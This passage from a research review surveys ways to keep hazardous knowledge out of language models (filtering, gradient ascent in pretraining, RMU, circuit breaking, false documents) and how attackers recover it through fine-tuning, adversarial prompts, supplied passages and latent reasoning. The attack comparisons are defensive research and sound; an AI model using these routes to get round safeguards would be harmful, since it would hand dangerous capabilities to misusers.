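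These results don't carry over directly to hazardous knowledge. A developer who dislikes offensive language mostly wants the model to produce it rarely, which is possible even if the model knows it well. With hazardous knowledge, it matters whether anyone can get it out of the model at all. A conditionally trained model has learned the unwanted text in full, and someone who downloads its parameters can start the output with the bad label instead of the good one. Adversarial prompts, which don't require access to the parameters, also drew more and more unwanted text from all the models over ten rounds, with no clear sign of levelling off.

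### Why a small weight slows learning without preventing it

Suppose one parameter holds what the model knows about a subject, and each training step removes a fraction 0.1 × w of the remaining error, where w is the weight given to data on that subject. With w = 1, the error falls below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. With w = 0.1, this takes 459 steps, so the lower weight delays learning but doesn't prevent it if training runs long enough.

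The result changes if other text pushes the same parameter towards a different value. If the rest of the data is best fit by a value of 0 and the forget domain, with weight w, is best fit by 1, training settles at w/(1 + w). This is 0.5 when w is 1 and about 0.09 when w is 0.1. A low weight can therefore limit what a model learns, but only where the forget domain and other data conflict.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of competition by mixing invented biographies into ordinary web text and counting how many of the facts each model memorised. The researchers varied how often the biographies appeared, which has roughly the same average effect as varying their weight. When the biographies' share of the training text fell from 80% to 40%, a model with 70 million parameters needed roughly proportionally longer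 training to memorise them. Below 40%, the training time grew much faster. At 20%, the model memorised almost nothing even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

The explanation they propose is that a model has limited room and uses it where it reduces the total loss most. It should learn the biographies only if

> share × loss saved per unit of room on biographies > (1 − share) × loss saved per unit of room on other text

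The right-hand side shrinks as models grow, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns in the other text. Larger models should therefore learn the biographies at a smaller share, as they did in the experiments. At a fixed share, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly to above 60%.

This makes small weights risky. A developer might test a weight on a small model, find that the model learned nothing about the forget domain, and then train a large model that learns most of it. The threshold also depends on how often each fact appears. When Gu and colleagues kept only a random subset of the biographies and repeated each one more often, the models memorised more facts in total. A model might therefore learn the central facts of a hazardous subject, if they recur in many documents, even at a weight that keeps it from learning rarer facts.

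### Gradient ascent throughout pretraining

A negative weight avoids this problem because an ascent step never rewards the model for predicting the text. Glarou and Jaggi combined ascent with a filter in DETER. A classifier ranked web documents by how medical they were, and the researchers deleted the highest-ranked ones until they had removed 20% of all tokens. In a test, this cutoff caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it caught were not medical.

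For the ascent steps, they used only the top-ranked documents, which made up 5% of the original tokens. About 94% of these were medical. They chose a stricter cutoff than for filtering because training against a harmless document can make the model unlearn something useful, which is worse than leaving that document out of the training data.

Training included one ascent step on medical text after every 50 ordinary steps on the filtered text. The ascent step used five times the current learning rate for ordinary steps, or three times in the largest model. These steps added about 2% to the computation. The models had between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

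The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers from the PubMed archive until it predicted other PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered baseline did. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
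| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

As model size increased, the amount of fine-tuning needed after DETER rose more than fivefold, while the amount needed after document filtering hardly changed. The largest DETER model needed the most fine-tuning even though its ascent steps were weaker.

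For the RMU column, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered model, which had little medical knowledge to hide. Most studies instead apply it to a model that has learned the forget domain, and fine-tuning then recovers the hidden knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's result shows that RMU adds about 50% to a filtered model's resistance at the largest size. It doesn't show that RMU alone is more robust than filtering, a claim that would contradict every earlier comparison.

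#### Damage to biology

Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured the loss on the correct answers to questions in several subjects. For the models with 1.03 billion parameters, the loss was higher than the unfiltered baseline's by these amounts:

| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| Token removal | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 |
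| Filtering, then RMU | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 |
| DETER | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 |

Adding ascent to the filter raised the medical loss by another 2.82 and the biology loss by only 0.15. Token removal and RMU both did more damage to biology and gave less resistance to fine-tuning.

Ascent was less selective in smaller models. With 113 million parameters, it roughly doubled the damage to biology questions, from 0.49 to 1.01. Loss on biology abstracts rose about 1.1 times as much as loss on medical papers, compared with 1.3 times for document filtering alone, so ascent affected the two subjects almost equally on that kind of text. Applying ascent only to medical tokens, rather than to whole documents, could lower this ratio to 1.04, but the model then needed only 2.4 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model, instead of 3.1 times.

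#### When to start

Ascent produced more resistance to fine-tuning when it started late. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting 60% of the way through pretraining raised the fine-tuning needed from 13.5 to 16.0 times the filtered model's, but also raised the damage on biology questions from 0.70 to 1.02. The researchers kept the number of ascent steps the same, so the steps were closer together when ascent started later. To check whether the closer spacing explained the advantage, they used it from the start of pretraining in the smallest model, and resistance fell slightly.

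Rathi and Radford had found the opposite for loss masking, which became much less effective when they delayed it. The results probably differ because DETER filters the data from the first step, so the model learns little medicine before ascent begins, whereas a model trains on medical text until loss masking begins. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, a model has not yet developed separate internal features for medicine and related subjects, so ascent damages features that these subjects share. Larger models may develop separate features sooner, which would explain why they lost less resistance relative to the gain in biology when ascent started early.

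However, ascent does not work if it is left until after pretraining. When the researchers applied it to the finished 521-million-parameter filtered model, the model needed only 4–6% more fine-tuning than before. The ascent steps seem to need ordinary training between them, or at least after them.

#### Keeping the two kinds of step apart

DETER keeps separate running averages of recent gradients for ordinary steps and ascent steps. A comparison in the smallest model shows how much this matters:

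| Averages | Rise in medical loss | Rise in biology loss | Fine-tuning ÷ document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.47 | 0.57 | 1.66 |
| Shared | 10.99 | 25.60 | 1.62 |

This test used weaker ascent steps than the main experiment. With shared averages, the model had a much higher medical loss, but nearly all of the increase disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. The model also became useless at biology. A developer who compared the two models only by medical loss would choose the worse one.

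#### Other ways to suppress, and suppression without a filter

Glarou and Jaggi tried six alternatives to plain ascent in the smallest model. One stopped pushing a token down once its probability fell below that of a uniform guess. Three others flattened the model's predictions in different ways. The last two trained the model to imitate a weaker one on medical text, either its own checkpoint from 5% of the way through pretraining or a small model trained on filtered data. Plain ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general loss, and its advantage seemed to persist at 224 million parameters. For example, imitating the early checkpoint raised the fine-tuning needed to about 1.4 times the filtered model's, while ascent with the same optimizer raised it to roughly twice the filtered model's.

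The researchers suspect that the alternatives do worse because they prescribe what the model should predict instead. With plain ascent, ordinary training determines what the model predicts instead.

Ascent also made the smallest model harder to fine-tune when Glarou and Jaggi left the medical documents in the training data, but combining it with filtering worked much better. Without a filter, ordinary steps teach medicine while ascent steps work against it. Glarou and Jaggi think a larger model might have room to keep medical knowledge while suppressing it in its output. Filtering avoids this kind of latent knowledge.

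### Harder to relearn, but not necessarily more absent

The filtered model is close to one that never learned medicine, so the only medical knowledge left for ascent to remove is what the model picked up from related subjects and from medical documents that the filter missed. Token removal gives a rough idea of how much this could matter, because it also deletes medical words from documents that are mostly about something else. At the largest model size, undoing token removal took 2.2 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, while undoing DETER took 20.4 times as much. The comparison isn't exact, because token removal has labelling errors of its own, but missing knowledge probably explains only a small part of DETER's resistance.

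The losses before fine-tuning support the same conclusion. In the 521-million-parameter models, filtering raised the loss on PubMed papers by 0.23, and DETER raised it by 11.10. This means that the probability given to the correct next token (as a geometric mean) was about 1.3 times lower than the baseline's for the filtered model and about 66,000 times lower for the DETER model. A model that had never read about medicine would behave like the filtered one. The DETER model has learned to avoid predicting medical text, and an attacker has to undo this first.

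DETER could be worse than filtering by the strict definition of absence. If a fact appears only in documents that the filter deletes, a filtered model's parameters cannot contain any information about it. A DETER model has trained on some of those documents by gradient ascent, so its parameters depend on their contents. If ascent made the true answer less likely than the false ones, someone who knew about the training could look for the answer that the model avoids. Nobody has tried this on a DETER model, and ascent on whole documents may leave only faint traces of individual facts.

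The Anamnesis Index, an older measure of unlearning, divides the time an unlearned model takes to relearn the deleted data by the time a model retrained without that data takes to learn it. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains. A value far above 1 suggests that the developer has changed the parameters too much, which could make the deleted data easier to detect. Glarou and Jaggi's ratio of DETER to filtering has much the same form and reaches 20. The index was designed for privacy, where the ideal is a model that looks as if it had never seen the data. A developer worried about weapons may prefer a higher value, but a higher value doesn't mean that the removal is more complete.

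#### Slowing fine-tuning without removing anything

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be slow to relearn a capability even when it has lost none of its knowledge. Their method, SpecDef, rewrites some of a model's parameters so that its outputs stay the same but the loss changes much more sharply when anyone adjusts the parameters. Ordinary training steps then overshoot, and the model breaks down before it learns anything. On a range of standard tests, the altered models scored within about one percentage point of the originals.

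Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on such defences. For a broad class of methods that slow down training, an attacker who understands the method can restore fast learning with an amount of work that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. They recommend these methods against accidental misuse, but not against a skilled attacker. It is unclear whether DETER belongs to this class, since it changes what the model predicts as well as how quickly it learns. But if its extra resistance comes from hindering training, somebody may find a way around it, whereas an attacker can't avoid having to teach a model facts that its parameters don't contain.

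Relearning speed also depends on how the attacker trains. In the same study, the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 41% on the biology questions before either attack. One attack raised its score to 48% after 510 steps, while another raised it to 62% after about 126. These were the original multiple-choice questions, and a model can guess many of the answers from the options, so part of the gain may be better test-taking.

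#### What the PubMed test measures

Every model in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments quickly reached the baseline's loss on PubMed papers. The largest filtered model took two or three optimizer steps, and the largest DETER model took about 51. No model can learn much medicine in three steps. As in Rathi and Radford's experiment, the baseline had trained on educational web pages, so a fine-tuned model can catch up largely by learning the style of research papers.

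The researchers checked this by measuring the loss on medical questions at the moment when each model matched the baseline on PubMed. For the 521-million-parameter models, the differences from the baseline were:

| Method | Medical question loss before fine-tuning | When PubMed loss matched |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token removal | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
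| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The filtered model had not become any better at answering medical questions. Its "recovery" was almost entirely stylistic, so 0.10–0.13 million is a poor estimate of how many tokens it takes to teach a filtered model medicine. The factor of 20 comes from dividing by this small number, so it is an unreliable measure of how much DETER would slow down an attacker who wants medical knowledge.

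By this point, RMU's effect on the questions had almost vanished. DETER's had shrunk by more than half after about ten times as much fine-tuning. When the researchers continued the attack to 8 million tokens, the DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered model, but no longer worse than the token-removal model. The same was true of the models with 1.03 billion parameters after 16 million tokens. Ascent therefore delayed relearning for a while, as measured by the questions, but deleting medical words more carefully eventually worked equally well.

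#### Telling an obstacle from missing knowledge

The simplest way to separate the two explanations would be to teach both models facts that neither could already know. A researcher could invent a drug, write articles about its side effects, and fine-tune the filtered model and the DETER model on some of them. If the DETER model learns about the drug more slowly than the filtered model, but learns invented facts about history just as fast, then ascent has created an obstacle to learning medicine.

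A second experiment could look for differences in what the models know, using the T and V test. The researcher would choose independent medical facts that occur only in the deleted documents, fine-tune each model on half of them, and test it on the rest:

| Filtered model on V | DETER model on V | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Near guessing | Near guessing | The facts are absent from both, and slower relearning is an obstacle |
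| Above guessing | Near guessing | Ascent removed knowledge that the filter had let through |
| Near guessing | Above guessing | Ascent left information about the deleted facts |

The middle result would need a follow-up, because the DETER model could also still hold the facts but be blocked from recovering them. More fine-tuning, with several different methods, would make that less likely. Glarou and Jaggi did neither experiment. Their evidence supports their description of medical knowledge as harder to acquire, but they leave open whether DETER models have less of it or only organise it differently.

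#### How much protection this gives

The obstacle is small in absolute terms. For the largest DETER model, the 2.09 million fine-tuning tokens equal about 0.01% of its pretraining data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning takes about 0.013 exaFLOPs, which costs a few cents at the prices used in the protein study. The trend up to 1.03 billion parameters is encouraging, but real models are far larger, and the researchers pretrained only one model for each setting and tested only medicine.

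They also didn't compare DETER with SGTM. Undoing SGTM took 92 million tokens of biology, but the two studies used baselines and test texts too different to show which method is better. A direct comparison would be particularly useful because SGTM lets some parameters learn from the labelled text, while DETER pushes all of them away from it.

Labeling errors could weaken DETER in two ways. If the classifier misses a medical document, the document stays in the ordinary training data and is also left out of the ascent steps. Those steps can then counteract it only if their effect spreads to similar text. If the classifier missed a whole subfield, such as dentistry, the ascent steps might do little to keep the model from learning it. The researchers did not vary the classifier's quality.

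### Training on false documents

A developer can also teach the model something wrong about a subject by keeping w at 1 but replacing the true text with false text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried this with false biology papers, which added no convincing protection beyond filtering. They had reason to expect it to work, because researchers at Anthropic had already changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents.

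The researchers suspect that their documents failed to create coherent false beliefs because a language model had rewritten each paper separately. If one rewritten paper says that a protein binds to one receptor and another names a different receptor, a model trained on both has no consistent falsehood to learn.

Inconsistent errors could also reveal the right answer. Suppose a question has ten plausible answers and the false documents use the nine wrong ones equally often. The model then learns to predict the nine wrong answers but not the right one, and an attacker who understood how the documents were made could find the right answer by elimination. Repeating a single false answer everywhere would avoid this, but the developer would have to invent a consistent alternative version of the whole subject, and somebody would have to check that none of it was accidentally true.

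O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar approach on behaviour with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They rewrote answers to harmful requests so that the model would appear to help while giving wrong instructions. This did little to stop attacks that made the model comply, whereas circuit breaking worked fairly well against them. They think much more carefully designed false documents might still be useful if the tests could distinguish real knowledge from familiarity with the subject.

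## Knowledge supplied in the prompt or inferred from what remains

Without any fine-tuning, a model can also use knowledge its parameters never stored. A user can paste the information into the prompt, or the model can fetch it with a search tool. The model may also work out a missing fact from related facts that the developer kept.

### Open-book questions

O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of supplying knowledge in the prompt with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which a commercial language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers in the forget domain. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The *Deep Ignorance* models saw only the question in the closed-book version and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

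The filtered models did well on the open-book questions, where the prompt included an abstract containing the answer. They had not learned the subject, but they could still find the answer in the text. Models with circuit breaking, whether filtered or not, had trouble answering correctly even with the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any forget-domain text, including text in the prompt.

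No defence held when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the passage. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the passage supplies what the filter removed:

| What the attacker does | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the question | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Adds a passage with the answer | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tunes on the forget domain | Resists | Fails | Resists |
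| Fine-tunes, then adds a passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other because each stops an attack that defeats the other. The combination also held up better when the researchers put 16 answered practice questions before the real one. Circuit breaking resisted this attack better than filtering alone did. But anyone who downloads the parameters can carry out both steps in the last row, so adding circuit breaking to an open-weight model mainly stops people who would give the model a document but wouldn't modify the model first.

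### The argument that deletion cannot be enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect deletion cannot stop a model from acting on forbidden knowledge. They use "ununlearning" for the process of putting removed or never-learned knowledge back through the prompt. If M is the original model and M̂ the model without the knowledge, an attacker looks for a context such that

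> M(question) ≈ M̂(context + question)

One example uses six basic concepts: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose the developer deletes everything about tigers. Deleting "big" and "striped" as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. If those concepts remain, a user can define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can then reason about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to screen prompts and outputs, but they expect this screening to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

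The paper argues its case without experiments, and the argument is weaker the more information a user has to supply. A user can define a tiger in one sentence, so deleting the definition achieves almost nothing. The forget-domain papers in *Deep Ignorance*, however, contain about 150 million tokens, and deleting that much detail at least means a user has to find the right passage before supplying it.

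O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little, because someone who can give it a search tool could also search without it. Their own test fits this, since a non-expert with the abstract could have answered the questions unaided. The reply is weaker for a document that a novice can find but not understand. A filtered model with good general knowledge of biology might explain the document or connect it to a second one. Measuring that would require questions that non-experts still get wrong with the passage in front of them.

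A model's ability to use knowledge from its prompt can even help a company that hosts the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it serves trusted users. This would serve much the same purpose as GRAM's removable modules but require no special training. Roland and colleagues point out that a developer can monitor a closed model's prompts and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. They add that reading millions of tokens of virology takes compute that a model with the knowledge in its parameters does not need.

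Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and reading a prompt takes about two, so having a model read a textbook in three separate conversations takes about as much compute as fine-tuning it on the textbook once. That is a real expense for a company with millions of users, but it would hardly hinder an attacker who needs one answer.

### A fact can outlive its text

Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that says the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but keeps an article about its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. The date is still there for anyone who can subtract. In symbols, let Y be the deleted answer, D the retained data and θ the parameters of a model trained only on D. The parameters can depend on the answer only through the data, so

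> I(θ; Y) ≤ I(D; Y)

The right-hand side reaches zero only if the retained data contains no clue to the answer, so deleting all of a fact's text is not enough by itself. A model can therefore fail the strict definition of absence even if it never makes the inference, because someone could ask it about the anniversary and do the subtraction themselves.

The same limit applies to gradient routing. Text that implies a fact without stating it will usually carry a retain-domain label, so the shared parameters learn from it and keep what they learned after ablation. Routing might have an advantage when such text has no label, because the dedicated parameters could absorb part of it, but nobody has shown that absorption extends to indirect clues.

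### Finding Paris from its distances

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases in which a model reaches a conclusion that requires real reasoning, none of which appears in its prompt or output. The best-known test of whether models can do this, by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) in *Connecting the Dots*, was motivated by the worry that a model could piece together censored knowledge from scattered hints.

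Researchers gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 statements giving the distance or direction from each hidden city to known cities. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. One distance only places a city somewhere on a circle, so the model had to combine many examples to locate it. None of the examples gave the hidden city's real name or described anything in it.

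The fine-tuned models correctly named the cities behind "City 50337" and the other labels 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. Random guessing among the five cities would be right 20% of the time. The models also assigned 57% probability to the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

In another of the five tasks, the models learned from individual coin flips how biased each coin was. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' direct answers were not very accurate, but the researchers could identify the correct bias for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models by comparing the probabilities they gave. The larger GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both.

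The inference seems to happen during training. When GPT-3.5 was instead given up to 200 examples in its prompt and asked for an immediate answer, it essentially failed to identify the cities.

These tasks are easier than inferring a deleted hazard for two reasons. The clues made up the whole fine-tuning set, whereas real clues would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. The models also already knew a great deal about Paris. A commenter on a post by Treutlein and colleagues argued that fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to a concept the model already had, which hardly counts as reasoning. A second commenter found the result more worrying, because a model could use inferred concepts to form further ones. The researchers thought in 2024 that models then were unlikely to make dangerous inferences of this kind, but expected the ability to improve with model size.

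### Combining facts with and without written reasoning

Later experiments suggest that the ability has improved in large models. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models as capable as GPT-4o could combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning only if they wrote out the intermediate step. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one without writing it out. The facts that remain after filtering are natural, so the failure with invented facts may understate the risk.

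*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a blog post from early 2026, tested models on questions that combine facts they already knew. One example asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without writing out any reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions correctly and 34% of three-step ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Gemini's accuracy fell more than it would have if all steps were independent and equally reliable, in which case 60% on two steps would imply about 46% on three.

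Small models are far worse at using facts supplied in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the necessary facts in the prompt as seven short sentences about three people's birth years and who was born in the same year as whom. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with eight billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The best reached about 50%, and most of its advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

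The *Deep Ignorance* models were slightly smaller and trained on about half as much text. Their failure to answer questions about the forget domain is therefore weak evidence that a much larger filtered model would also fail, since the larger model could infer more of the same missing knowledge from the data that remains.

Most current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes three ways this could help. The model may hit on the right answer by exploring more possibilities, recall a fact that its parameters encode but that it cannot produce directly, or derive a fact that its parameters don't encode from others that they do. As an example of derivation, a model that doesn't know which club hosted Oasis's early gigs might infer that it was the Boardwalk from knowing that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk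 was a well-known club there. The paper concludes that recall accounts for most of the benefit. Written reasoning should therefore recover more knowledge after suppression, which leaves facts encoded, than after deletion, when the model can only derive them or guess.

### Reinventing a deleted algorithm

Much hazardous knowledge consists of procedures, which take more than two or three steps to derive. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, made models with 4 to 12 billion parameters forget one well-known algorithm at a time, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. They then set programming problems that needed the algorithm to finish within a time limit. The models could run code and revise failed attempts. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over 20 algorithms:

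| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7% | 13% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35% | 41% | 73% |

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. All 11 were among the 12 that a programming site rates as relatively easy, and the models recovered none of the 6 it rates as harder. A general hint about the approach added only 5 to 9 percentage points, while a full explanation helped much more, so lacking the details held these models back more than lacking the general idea.

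Since the researchers used post-hoc unlearning, some of the successes may come from knowledge that remained in the models. The failures are also hard to interpret, because a model can fail to reconstruct an algorithm when it has lost a cue for recalling it. In a separate test on four models that had not undergone unlearning, just preventing them from writing the algorithm's name lowered the success rate by an average of 23 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current language models have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms, but the models they tested are too small to support that conclusion for the strongest systems.

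The test was also easier than laboratory work in one respect, because a program gave the models the result of each attempt within seconds. Feedback on what had gone wrong raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate from 21% to 30%, but did not help it recover any additional algorithms. Someone who tries a model's guess in a biology laboratory might wait weeks for a result and still not know which step failed.

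### Removing the facts that imply other facts

A developer could remove the clues as well. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "deep" if nobody can deduce the target fact from the facts that remain, and "superficial" otherwise. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues tried to achieve deep unlearning with relationships from the Harry Potter books. The fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings can be deduced from two facts about their father or two about their mother. Removing one fact from each pair blocks both deductions, so a developer needs to remove only two facts instead of four. The researchers used an algorithm to find the set of removals that would take the least other knowledge from the model.

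They chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains and found about 30 chains per fact. The table shows the results of gradient ascent on two models. The third column gives a score that reaches 1 when every chain is broken, and the fourth gives the share of nearby facts on which the model's answers did not change:

| Model | Facts removed | Chains broken | Nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
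| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| | Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The perfect score for Gemma means little, because that model's answers changed on every nearby fact. Careful selection avoided this damage but left many chains intact. Wang and colleagues measured the models' confidence in each fact and did not try to restore the facts by fine-tuning, so even where chains were broken, the facts may still be latent in the models.

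Deleting data before training would avoid the latent knowledge but not the trade-off. A filter would have to remove every document that states the chosen links, and in biology many of those links would be ordinary textbook knowledge. The developer would also need to know the chains in advance. Family relationships in a novel are easy to map, but a list of all the ways to derive a dangerous technique would be hard to compile, and keeping it would be dangerous.

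### Whether search and reasoning make deletion obsolete

Some people expect both deletion and routing to lose their value as models become agents that search the web and reason for hours. People worked out the existing dangerous techniques, so a sufficiently capable model could in principle work them out too, and it could look up most of the steps. To prevent this by filtering, a developer might have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be of little use to scientists.

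The common answer that hazardous work depends on tacit knowledge is a poor defence of filtering. People acquire this practical know-how by doing something and rarely write it down, so an unfiltered model would lack it too. The answer does give a good reason to doubt that a search tool can turn a novice into an expert.

Filtering matters most for written detail that is hard to find or put together, such as a remark about a failed experiment in an obscure paper. A model trained on everything may have absorbed thousands of such remarks. A filtered model has to know what to look for, find it and recognise that it matters. The algorithm experiment supports the view that, at least in small models, reasoning replaces this kind of detail less easily than it replaces a simple idea. Search is probably a more immediate threat to filtering than reasoning is, since it supplies the detail directly and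 works with today's filtered models.

How much protection remains depends on who controls the text given to the model. If a company hosts the model, it can monitor searches for hazardous material, whereas it sees knowledge stored in the parameters only when that knowledge appears in an answer. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody monitors the prompt, and filtering withholds only what they cannot find elsewhere. That protection is slight for material that is already easy to find, such as the viral sequences in the protein study.
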